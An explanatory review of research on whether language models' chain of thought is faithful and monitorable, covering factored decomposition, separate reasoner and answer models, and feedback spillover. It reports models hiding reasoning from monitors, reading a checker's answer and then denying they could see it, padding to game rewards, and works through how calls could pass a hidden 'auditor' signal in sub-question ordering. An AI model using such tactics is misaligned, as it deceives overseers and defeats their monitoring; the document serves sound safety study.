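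A model's answer often seems to be settled before it starts reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the final answers of five small models from their internal activations just before they began to reason. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social norms and sport. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most. When Cox and colleagues pushed the activations towards the wrong answer, the models often gave it, and their reasoning sometimes included made-up facts that supported it. One chain of thought included the claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The wrong answer followed from that text, so the text was sufficient, but the false claim had not produced the answer.

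Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same pattern in decisions about whether to call a tool. They could sometimes read the decision from the activations before the model wrote its first reasoning token. Changing the activations reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

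Whether a model can compute the answer while reading the question depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On a corrected version of MMLU, the final answer was often detectable from the start, and stopping as soon as it was clear saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, stopping early saved up to 30%. So the argument that a model can't compute the answer while reading is reasonable for a sum of fifteen numbers but weak for MMLU, one of the five tasks in the table.

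### A code between two roles

Researchers found this problem years before reasoning models existed. In a method called rationalisation, one network selects a few words from a text and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are supposed to explain the classification. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how the first network can instead work out the class itself and signal it by selecting the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. The second network then classifies every text correctly from words that don't explain the class. In an experiment with beer reviews, one pair of networks classified a review as negative from "looks", "no", "no" and a full stop, leaving out the review's comparison of the beer to swamp water.

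The paper's remedy was a third network that tries to classify the text from the words the selector left out. If this network succeeds, the selector has withheld the real evidence and loses reward. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for a chain of thought, because the model writes its reasoning freely rather than selecting it from the question.

Research on rationalisation offers some evidence that giving the two roles the same weights, as Markovian training does, doesn't favour a private code as much as it seems to. *FR* (2022) let the two networks share the part that turns words into internal representations, and argued mathematically that the second network then can't reliably read the right class from uninformative words. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), this gave the largest improvement among the methods proposed against such collusion. But the proof assumes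 a network that picks words from a given text, so it doesn't cover a language model, which can choose between equally informative phrases. Developers can also give the two roles different weights, or use a reader whose weights never change.

### What happens to the auditor's remark

Without the question, the answerer in the auditor example can get information about the auditor only from the chain of thought. The writer still has the remark in its input and can act on it while reasoning. If it treats auditors differently, it could write 142 + 6 + 22 = 160, and the answerer would report 160. Checking the sum would reveal the error but not its cause. The restriction still helps, because the remark's effect appears in text that a monitor can check, whereas an unrestricted model could write 170 and then answer 160.

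Jia and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit while leaving the question available to the deployed model. They changed only how the weights are updated during training. One of their methods blocks the answer's attention to the prompt during the update. This is a weaker restriction than deleting the question, because the activations for the reasoning tokens still carry information from the prompt. Another method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight update.

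One test of these methods used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, and its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made the number appear more often, though a chain of thought that concludes with the wrong hinted answer will contain the number whether or not it mentions the hint. In a programming task, models learned to pass the visible tests with a table of memorised answers. None of the methods stopped this, but three of the four made the table show up in the reasoning, where it had almost never appeared before.

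CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training on general mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model followed wrong hints about as often as it did with ordinary training, but when it did, its reasoning showed a trace of the hint about 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues could not run the attention-blocking methods at this scale because they are incompatible with the fast attention software normally used in training, and the extra computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length.

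## Solving sub-questions in separate contexts

Factored decomposition spreads the reasoning over many model calls, most of which receive only a small part of the task. One call splits the question, separate calls answer the parts without access to the rest, and a final call combines the answers. By contrast, when the question is hidden only from the answering step, one model still reads the whole prompt and writes all of the reasoning.

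The design draws on factored cognition, a hypothesis from 2018 that large tasks can be divided into small and mostly independent ones. If so, no single worker needs to see the whole task, and an overseer can check each piece separately. Selection-Inference, an earlier method for language models, applied a similar restriction to single steps. One model call picks a few relevant facts, and another draws a conclusion from those facts alone. This should make the written reasoning more faithful, but the method's developers did not measure whether it did. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured faithfulness for factored decomposition.

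### How the calls fit together

The splitting call reads the question and writes a list of sub-questions, some of which contain placeholders for answers it does not have yet. In one worked example, the task is to find the maiden name of the wife of basketball's all-time leading scorer. The sub-questions are who holds the record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. Only the first can be answered straight away, so the system sends it to a fresh context that otherwise contains only general instructions and some examples.

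The answer goes back to the splitting call, which fills it in, rewords or drops sub-questions if necessary, and sends out the next one. This repeats until the splitting call signals that it has enough information. The combining call then receives the original question, the answer choices and all the sub-questions with their answers, and picks one of the choices.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared solving sub-questions in separate contexts with ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of sub-questions and answers within a single context. The intermediate method helps separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using separate contexts.

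### The 2023 experiments

The model was an assistant built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions require several facts or steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Test set | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
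|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Mean | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Splitting the question within one context barely lowered the score, but answering the parts in separate contexts, known as factored decomposition, lowered it by another 3.8 points. Factored decomposition kept only a third of chain of thought's gain over answering without reasoning, and on OpenBookQA it scored lower than answering without reasoning.

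The researchers then tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning short after each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. A higher score means the model needed more of the reasoning. In the corruption test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step and regenerate the steps after it. They then counted how often the final answer changed.

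Two further tests added a bias that the model was unlikely to mention. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example was "A", and the researchers looked only at questions where "A" was wrong.

| Test | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
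| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when the examples always have "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

Most of the improvement in the corruption test came from the decomposition format, which raised the figure from 9.6% to 28.7% even in one context. The instructions may explain part of the rest. The combining call was told that the sub-answers were definitely correct and that it should defer to them entirely, so a model that followed these instructions would use a corrupted sub-answer whether or not the calls were isolated.

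Isolation made a clearer difference in the truncation and suggested-answer tests. Factored decomposition did much better in both than chain of thought or decomposition in one context, and decomposition in one context did about as well as chain of thought or worse. The three methods differed little in the test with "A", and the researchers attributed the gain of 2.1 points to noise.

When users introduced themselves with an opinion, answers from factored decomposition disagreed with them 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. An unbiased model would disagree half the time, so factored decomposition looked less biased. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't count this as evidence of greater faithfulness, because the sub-questions had probably just failed to convey the users' views. The result still illustrates how isolation works, since an opinion left out of a sub-question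 can't influence the answer to it.

### Newer work on isolated contexts

These results come from one model that predates today's reasoning models, but the underlying problem persists. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledge relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their reasoning and correct it without saying so. So when the answer stays the same in a corruption test, the model may have silently corrected the mistake.

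More recent research on isolated contexts mostly measures ability, but one experiment comes close to testing faithfulness. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues trained models of about 3 million parameters to evaluate Go positions on a 4×4 board. Their recursive model passes each sub-problem to a fresh copy of itself and gets back only the answer. Its final answer about who would win was correct for 99.2% of positions, compared with 96.9% for a model that wrote everything in one context.

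The researchers then counted a verdict only if the written search was a valid proof, with legal moves and correct results for every position it relied on. The recursive model's score fell to 96.9% and the other model's to 81.6%. The model that kept everything in its context reached the right verdict without a valid proof on about 15% of positions, and the recursive model did so on about 2%. Both models were trained on a solver's search traces, so the result may not carry over to models that develop their own way of reasoning.

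Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. If the result of an inner sub-problem happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, a model that still has this result in its context may learn to copy it instead of doing the last step. Isolation prevents this. If a call receives only the sub-question $s$, its answer is a function $g(s)$, so changing the surrounding text cannot change the answer unless it changes $s$.

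With enough training data, the single-context model caught up with the recursive model on test problems like those in training. But its accuracy collapsed on traces only modestly longer than the training ones, while the recursive model stayed accurate. Yang and colleagues also prove that a model can do perfectly on complete traces and still fail when given one of the sub-problems alone. Overseers worry about steps that depend on something other than what they appear to use, and the copied result is a harmless example.

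Agents already use isolated contexts for practical reasons. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long prompt outside the context and let the model write code that searches it and calls the model on excerpts. With GPT-5, this method beat compaction by a median of 26% across their benchmarks, at comparable cost. Isolation may help partly because irrelevant text around a problem shortens a model's reasoning about it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) studies this effect by giving models the same problems with and without such text. Separate contexts can therefore improve performance on long inputs, unlike on the short questions of 2023. But the main model in *Recursive Language Models* can look up any part of the prompt, so only the calls it makes are isolated.

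### The routing problem

In a single long context, a model can hide a message almost anywhere, because every later step has access to it. Schulz points out that task decomposition restricts this, because a sub-task receives only the text sent to it. The message has to be in that text, which still has to make sense as part of the visible task. Schulz calls this a routing problem. The argument is theoretical, and Schulz notes that few of the proposed techniques for preventing encoded reasoning have been tested.

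Suppose the splitting call divides the auditor's list into pairs. Four calls work out 14 + 27, 9 + 33, 18 + 41 and 6 + 22, and return 41, 42, 59 and 28. Two more calls add these to get 83 and 87, and a last call adds 83 and 87 to get 170. The model can treat auditors differently in this last addition only if the last call's input indicates that an auditor is asking. A signal in the wording of "What is 14 + 27?" would not help, because that question goes to a different call.

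How hard the routing is depends on where the fact comes from. If the auditor is mentioned only in a note attached to the first pair of numbers, and only the first call reads that note, the call can pass the fact on only through its answer. If the call can answer in a full sentence, its wording can carry a signal, but the second-round question contains only "41 + 42" unless the splitting call copies the wording too. If the system accepts only a number, the signal has to be in the number, and anyone can check that 42 is wrong when the correct answer is 41.

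In factored decomposition, however, the signal doesn't have to pass through every addition. The splitting call receives all the answers and writes all the later sub-questions, so once it has recognised the signal in the first answer, it can put a new signal directly into the last sub-question. The calls can share a code because they all use the same weights.

In the running example, the remark about the auditor is in the original prompt, so routing is hardly a problem. The splitting call reads the remark at the start and later writes the last sub-question itself. It could ask for 87 + 83 when an auditor is asking, and for 83 + 87 otherwise. Isolation is therefore most effective against information found during a sub-task and least effective against information in the original prompt.

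### The calls that see everything

The combining call has even less need for a code, because it reads the original prompt. It could ignore the 170 and report 160 to an auditor. A monitor that compared the sub-answers with the final answer would notice this, whereas it might miss a wrong addition buried in a single chain of thought. But if the question is less clear-cut, the final answer can depart from the sub-answers without obviously contradicting them.

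In the suggested-answer test, accuracy still fell by 9.2 points with factored decomposition. The sub-question calls did not include the user's suggestion unless the splitting call repeated it, so the bias presumably entered when the model split the question or combined the sub-answers.

Bias in how a question is split into sub-questions is harder to spot. Turpin's forum post *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* gives the example of a language model with libertarian leanings that answers a policy question by choosing an economic model biased towards libertarian conclusions. The bias is then in the choice of what to ask, so every sub-answer and the way they are combined can still be correct.

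The same is true of the auditor's list. The splitting call can group the numbers so that the last addition is 83 + 87, or swap 27 and 18 between the two halves so that it is 74 + 96, and the total is 170 either way. If the model uses odd subtotals for most people and even ones for auditors, the two correct subtotals indicate to the last call whether an auditor is asking, even when answers are restricted to plain numbers.

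#### Restricting the combining call

A developer could withhold the original question from the combining call, as Markovian training does for the answering step, but would then need another way to specify how to combine the sub-answers. Alternatively, a conventional program could combine them. In the auditor example, the program would add 83 and 87, and there would be no last call to receive a signal. Schulz describes a related approach, program-aided reasoning, in which the model first writes an algorithm for producing the answer and then fills in its inputs, so the visible reasoning must lead to the answer. Schulz warns that such structure could greatly reduce performance and might not work for general problem solving.

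#### Restricting the splitting call

The most reliable way to restrict the splitting call is to fix the split in advance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

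The researchers decided beforehand how to split this task, so no call could choose the split. Ordinary software passed each position on and recorded the moves. The strategy also determines every correct move and position, so correct replies cannot carry a hidden message, as with a knapsack table that a program can recompute. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that running isolated agents on such small steps makes it harder for them to collude, but they did not test this. The argument is convincing for this puzzle but much weaker for tasks where nobody knows the right strategy in advance, which are the tasks people most want a capable model for.

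When a model has to decide how to split a problem, it can be called several times to propose splits and several more times to vote on them. Meyerson and colleagues tried this on multiplication of large numbers and reported promising early results. Voting removes occasional mistakes but may not remove a bias that all the calls share because they use the same model.

Training the splitting call could make this problem worse. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write sub-questions as hints for a second model, which still saw the original question. The hints could give the second model a strategy for the solution, and a model that always received them came to rely on them too much. Although the hints were not a hidden code and the contexts were not isolated, the result suggests that if training rewards a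 splitting call for the success of later calls, its sub-questions will start to carry information beyond the question itself.

### What division costs

Two visible problems contributed to the accuracy lost in the 2023 experiments. The splitting call sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense alone, even though its instructions specified that someone else would answer each one without seeing the original problem, and included a warning not to write "the teacher" or "the father" without explaining who that was. And when the answering call replied "Unknown", the splitting call sometimes asked the same question again and failed again.

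Sub-answers could also conflict. One TruthfulQA question was about when to watch out for vampires, and one of the choices was that vampires aren't real. One sub-answer was that they don't exist, but later ones were about when they are active and whether the moon affects them. The final sub-answer was "During a new moon", and the combining call chose "in dark places".

*D²F-ReAG* (2026), a system for questions that require several searches, solves one sub-question, checks that the reasoning is reliable, and then rewrites the remaining sub-questions to fill in missing names and references. The rewriting draws on the reasoning behind the earlier answer as well as the answer itself. This would weaken isolation as an oversight measure, because some of that reasoning could pass into later sub-questions. If a more capable model split the original question, the sub-questions would need less rewriting.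 In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), strong open models produced usable splits in most cases, while weaker models were less dependable.

Every division also requires more calls. For the auditor's list, factored decomposition needs seven calls for the additions, four to write and update the list of sub-questions, and one to combine the answers, or 12 instead of one. The Towers of Hanoi system called the model at least three times for each move, which makes more than 3 million calls. It kept asking until one reply was ahead of every other by $k = 3$ votes. If a single reply is right with probability $p$, and all wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

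$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$, single replies would get about 1,000 of the million moves wrong. With the vote, the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1% if errors are independent. In practice they weren't entirely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.

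In theory, any problem a computer can solve can be divided this way. Yang and colleagues proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that a recursive model whose contexts hold $S$ tokens can carry out computations exponentially long in $S$, if $S$ is at least the length of the input. But the calls may have to be nested exponentially deep, and the model may solve the same sub-problem repeatedly, as PENCIL does with the knapsack problem.

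The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a sub-task can be solved without the original problem. In an experiment with logical formulas, Yang and colleagues put the whole original problem into every context so that each call would include the overall goal. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 98% of the easy problems, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of hard ones unlike any it had trained on. Each call excluded the other calls' scratch work but included the prompt, so a remark about an auditor in the prompt would have reached every call.

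Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, or whether the division is too hard to find. Checking a contract for contradictions, for example, can be hard to divide. A contract with a hundred clauses has 4,950 pairs of clauses, which separate calls could check one pair at a time. But three clauses can contradict each other even when any two of them are compatible, and there are 161,700 groups of three.

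## Separate models for the reasoning and the answer

Every call in factored decomposition uses the same weights, so each call can read any coded message that another can write. A proposal associated with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, divides the work between two models with different weights. A reasoner reads the question and writes the chain of thought, and a writer reads that chain of thought and produces the answer for the user. Developers train models to give answers that people like, and this design is meant to limit that training to the writer.

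The two models were first called Shoggoth and Face. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and AI researchers jokingly use the name for what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner.) Marks, Drori and colleagues (2025) found those terms loaded and called the models Mind and Face in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. In a version that Schulz describes, a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning before the writer sees it, and the writer also reads the question.

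### Shielding the reasoning and breaking a code

Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer has two purposes, and a version of the split can serve one without the other. The first is to keep training on the answer from affecting the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and answers alone, so an overseer loses a lot if training teaches the model to make its reasoning look innocent.

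The obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward, but this is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and that also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made similar mistakes. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), it found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out subtler effects, and it kept its policy of trying not to grade reasoning. Better software can fix such errors. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer is meant to keep the reward from shaping the reasoning indirectly, which can happen even when the grader sees only the answer.

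The other purpose of using separate models is to ensure that any hidden code in the reasoning works only if a second model understands it. If the reasoner in the auditor example marks auditors' requests by its choice between two synonyms, a writer with different weights has no reason to notice. Schulz argues that ordinary human language is the natural choice for models that have not agreed on another way to communicate. The two models might still develop a shared code if they train together, because a reward for the answer reinforces both.

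A writer that starts as a copy of the reasoner can serve the first purpose, since later training changes each model separately. It does little for the second, because it already shares the reasoner's habits.

The split also affects only codes that the writer has to understand. While reasoning, the reasoner reads its own text with its own weights, as any single model does. It could use private shorthand for ten thousand tokens and then state its conclusion in one plain sentence, which is all the writer would need. Another model could interfere with the shorthand only by taking part in the reasoning, for instance by paraphrasing or continuing it.

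### How pressure on the answer reaches the reasoning

Marks and colleagues use the term "feedback spillover" for the leak in which a reward or penalty that applies only to the answer also changes the chain of thought. They propose two mechanisms for it.

Spillover through shared weights happens because one network writes both the reasoning and the answer. If training teaches it to avoid a word in its answers, it may avoid the word in its reasoning too. For a single word, as one commenter on the research note pointed out, training might simply lower the word's score in the network's final layer, which the model uses to choose every token it writes.

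Spillover through later text depends on the model writing its reasoning before its answer. A model is more likely to use a word that already appears in its context, so attempts whose reasoning happens to avoid the penalised word tend to produce answers that avoid it too. These attempts receive higher rewards, and training reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning.

The researchers call these two explanations parametric and conditional spillover. One of the researchers later regretted the names because they sound like two different effects, when both explain the same one.

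### What separate weights change

Marks and colleagues trained with REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, in which the effect is easy to see. Let $q$ be the question, $c$ the chain of thought, $o$ the answer and $\theta$ the weights of a single model. After one attempt with reward $r$, and leaving out the step size, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = r\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid q, c)\big].$$

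Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that piece of text more likely. The reward is $r = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}}$, where the penalty $r_{\text{pen}}$ is zero or negative and depends only on how the answer looks. Because both gradients act on the same $\theta$, a penalty meant to change the model's answers also changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

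Now give the writer its own weights $\phi$:

$$\Delta\theta = (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q)$$

$$\Delta\phi = (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(o \mid q, c)$$

The gradient for the answer no longer updates $\theta$, which ends spillover through shared weights. But $r_{\text{pen}}$ is still in the reasoner's update. Suppose an answer loses one point if it contains the forbidden word, and the writer uses the word in 60% of its answers when the reasoning contains it and in 20% when it doesn't. Reasoning with the word then loses 0.6 points on average, and reasoning without it loses 0.2. Training will push the reasoner away from the word even though the penalty applies only to the answer.

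That pressure fades if the writer learns to avoid the word regardless of what it has read, because both averages then approach zero. Whether the word stays in the reasoning may therefore depend on which model learns faster.

The remedy that Marks and colleagues suggest is to delete the penalty from the reasoner's update:

$$\Delta\theta = r_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q).$$

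The reasoner now gains only from reasoning that helps with the task. Making the same deletion in a single model would stop spillover through later text but not through shared weights, so the full remedy needs both the deletion and separate models. The researchers proposed this combination in the discussion below their note but had not used it in the experiments they reported there.

This method works only if the developer can separate the task reward from the penalty. A program that checks a sum gives $r_{\text{task}}$ on its own. But when a person rates an answer seven out of ten, the score combines correctness, tone and tact, so there is no separate penalty to remove. Removing the penalty is also risky if it covers misbehaviour as well as impoliteness, because the reasoner is then no longer corrected for misbehaviour and will learn any that the task reward reinforces.

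### The detector puzzle

The 2025 experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. In one puzzle, the model reads descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and whether each one sets off a detector. It then has to work out whether a new object would set off the detector, and give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers deducted points each time the word "detector" appeared in the answer, up to a maximum, and did not grade the reasoning.

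With a single model, the word became rarer in the reasoning too, and in some runs it disappeared. Marks and colleagues then trained two models in tandem, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. This sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs. They consider the results some positive evidence for the split and describe their version as very naive. They also take the incomplete protection as a sign of spillover through later text, which fits the equations above.

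Losing the word "detector" is harmless, but a second set of experiments, reported for only one model, gives a better idea of what an overseer could lose. The model had access to a computer terminal and had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones. A small program checked its answer. The researchers had secretly added a random number to the expected answer, so the model could pass only by reading the answer inside the checking program or by altering the program.

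Penalising the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, almost eliminated it from the reasoning. The model usually wrote "answer" instead, but it still read the variable and passed just as often.

The researchers then replaced the word penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which penalised explanations that mentioned reading the checking program. The judge saw neither the reasoning nor the commands that the model ran. Early in training, the model openly noted in its reasoning the value it had found in the program. Later, it went back to the grid in its reasoning and worked through the puzzle without mentioning the program. In most attempts, the model even claimed in its explanation that it couldn't see the program, though it had read the program in the same turn.

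Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised several doubts about how far this generalises. The cheat was easy and needed little or no reasoning. There was only one task, cheating was the only way to succeed at it, and the penalty came about as close to grading the thoughts as a penalty on the output can. He also pointed out that models under the judge passed 82.6% of the time, compared with 93.8% without a penalty, so this kind of reward might not be worth using. One of the researchers replied that a single run four times as long had reached 87%, and that its reasoning mentioned the program even less. The researchers also said they had not needed to search hard for the effect, since "detector" and "ground truth" were the first words they tried.

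Qwen3-4B is a small model, and another commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between their reasoning and their answers. If a model treats both as parts of one response, nothing limits the effect of a penalty to only one of them.

### Omission, not steganography

These models stopped mentioning something or used an ordinary synonym for it, rather than hiding a message. A commenter drew this distinction, and Marks and colleagues agreed. The detector puzzle can be solved without the word "detector", and a model can copy a number out of a file without writing that it is doing so. If a task required the model to write out the forbidden idea at length, it would have to disguise the idea or fail.

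A participant in the same discussion had helped with a study that penalised a model for using a few characters' names in its reasoning during a test about what people in a story know. The model learned to replace them with nicknames or filler tokens, and did the same with names that had not appeared in training. Later checks found that the model's reasoning could depend on these replacements. The participant proposed penalising the names in the answer instead, but expected the model to simply leave them out there, since it no longer needs them by that point.

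A 2026 experiment with a much larger model points the same way. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained Qwen3-235B on school-level word problems with rewards that favoured hidden computation. In one version the model got two questions, with separate reasoning $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the reward was

$$R = \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}_2 = y_2] - \frac{|r_2|}{|r_1| + |r_2|},$$

or one point for a correct second answer minus the second question's share of all the reasoning. The model could have gained by quietly doing work on the second question while it appeared to reason about the first. It found something easier. If both pieces of reasoning take 200 tokens, the deduction is 0.5, and padding the first to 1,800 tokens reduces it to 0.1 with no hidden work at all. The model never put information about the second question into the first piece of reasoning, and it gamed the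 reward in every two-question version.

In another version, designed to make its reasoning less useful for teaching other models, the model did develop a weak code. It gave the right answer early, wrote a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argued for a wrong answer. A separate writer that took "wait" literally would probably accept the wrong answer, which is the kind of failure a second model is meant to cause.

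So far, shielding looks like the more urgent of the two purposes. Researchers can make a model leave things out by penalising a few words, while training seldom produces hidden codes as long as a simpler strategy earns the reward.

### When the task reward is wrong

Deleting the penalty from the reasoner's update doesn't help if the task reward favors the wrong behavior. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on rewards that contradicted the models' instructions. One rewarded answers above a stated word limit. Another rewarded preferring Gemini's responses to Claude's when the model was supposed to judge fairly. A third rewarded programs that passed some of their tests but failed at least one.

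All these rewards depended on the answer alone. By the end of training, the models did what the faulty reward favored in 87% of their answers, while their reasoning still mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the faulty answers. No penalty had trained the models to leave this behavior out of their reasoning. Yan and Hewitt think that a model mainly reasons about what its prompt contains, and the prompt never mentioned the real reward.

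They did not test a separate reasoner and writer, but one of their checks comes close. They gave the reasoning of each badly trained model to the original model, from before that training, and had it write the answer. The figures below are the percentages of answers with the faulty behaviour, averaged over the three models.

| Task | Trained on the correct reward | Trained on the faulty reward | Untrained model, given the faulty model's reasoning |
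|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Judging responses | 0 | 98 | 82 |
| Programming | 14 | 62 | 30 |
| Mean | 5 | 87 | 67 |

An untrained writer therefore reproduced most of the fault from reasoning that the monitor had mostly let through. The reasoning did not need to contain a secret code, because a long list of topics to cover leads any writer to a long answer. In the judging task, the reasoning often ended with the biased score, and the untrained writer copied it.

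Programming was different. Some of the trained models had reduced their reasoning to phrases such as "Output code", and in other cases the untrained model replaced the reasoning it was given with its own. Much of the fault was evidently in the weights that produced the answer. Using separate models would have removed part of this fault if the answering model had not been trained on the same faulty reward. In Kokotajlo's design, it normally would have been.

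Yan and Hewitt's remedy uses a single model. They show a language model a range of answers with their rewards and ask it what the reward seems to favour. Then they repeat the training with this description added to half of the prompts, and teach the model being trained to produce the resulting reasoning without the description. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and some of the reasoning contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, especially in the judging task. The method could be combined with separate reasoning and answering models, since it changes what the reasoning model writes about and not which model reads it.

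### Does the design train a deceiver?

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, objected to splitting the reasoner from the writer in discussions that followed the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. If raters reward pleasing answers and no one scores the reasoning, the writer is rewarded for leaving out whatever raters would dislike. The reasoner is trained to produce reasoning that helps the writer, so it may learn to work out, in plain English, how to get a misleading answer past the raters, even though it isn't trained to deceive. Demski regards the two models together as a single system that is good at deception.

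Demski also worried about what would happen if a developer discarded the writer and then trained the reasoner to be safe. He expected this training to remove some of the reasoner's skill at planning deception but leave some of it hidden, because the model had already learned the underlying patterns of reasoning.

The reply is that the reasoning then shows the deception. In the auditor example, the reasoner might write that the total is 170 but that an auditor should be told 160. The writer then reports 160 with a confident explanation. Anyone who compares the two texts can see the deception. In a single model, the pressure on the answer might have removed the incriminating sentence from the reasoning. Another participant in the discussion understood Kokotajlo to expect some censoring and mild deception from the writer, and considered that acceptable as long as the developers could inspect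 the reasoning.

Demski granted much of this. He had thought that training the writer in a way that made it more deceptive would spoil the reasoning as a warning signal, but he accepted that this needn't follow if the writer is a separate model and only it receives that training. He also thought a lie detector that works some of the time was better than none. But he still asked what a company would do with the warning. The company would have promised not to train on the reasoning and would have a strong financial motive to explain the problem away. It would also learn little from finding deception, having deliberately set up the conditions for it. He concluded that the split was an excellent experiment but a poor safety measure for deployed systems.

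One use he suggested was to pick out the attempts in which the reasoning and the answer are both honest and train a new system only on those. As Schulz warned, acting on what a monitor finds favours the misbehaviour it misses, even if nobody trains against the monitor directly. Here, the new system would learn from any dishonesty that passed the filter.

The strength of the reply depends on whether the reasoner keeps writing its plans down and on how its update is calculated. OpenAI has found that current models struggle to control their reasoning text even when told that someone monitors it, which supports the reply for now. In the simple split, the reasoner still earns more when the answer looks good, so it has an incentive to plan for the raters and to leave those plans out of its reasoning text. If the reward can be divided, deleting the penalty from the reasoner's update removes both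 incentives. Demski's objection still mostly holds where the only reward is a person's overall rating.

### How capable the writer should be

The participant who answered Demski expected the writer to be fairly unintelligent and suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, might be enough. Part of the hope was that such a writer couldn't scheme without help from the written reasoning. If it could, the reasoner presumably could too, and reading the reasoning would no longer offer much protection in any version of the design. Demski replied that his concerns were about the design as a standard for much stronger systems.

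Yan and Hewitt's programming results suggest another advantage of a weak writer. If the writer can't solve the problem itself, the reasoner has to spell out the solution, which gives a monitor something to read. With a writer that can solve the problem, the reasoner can just write "Output code".

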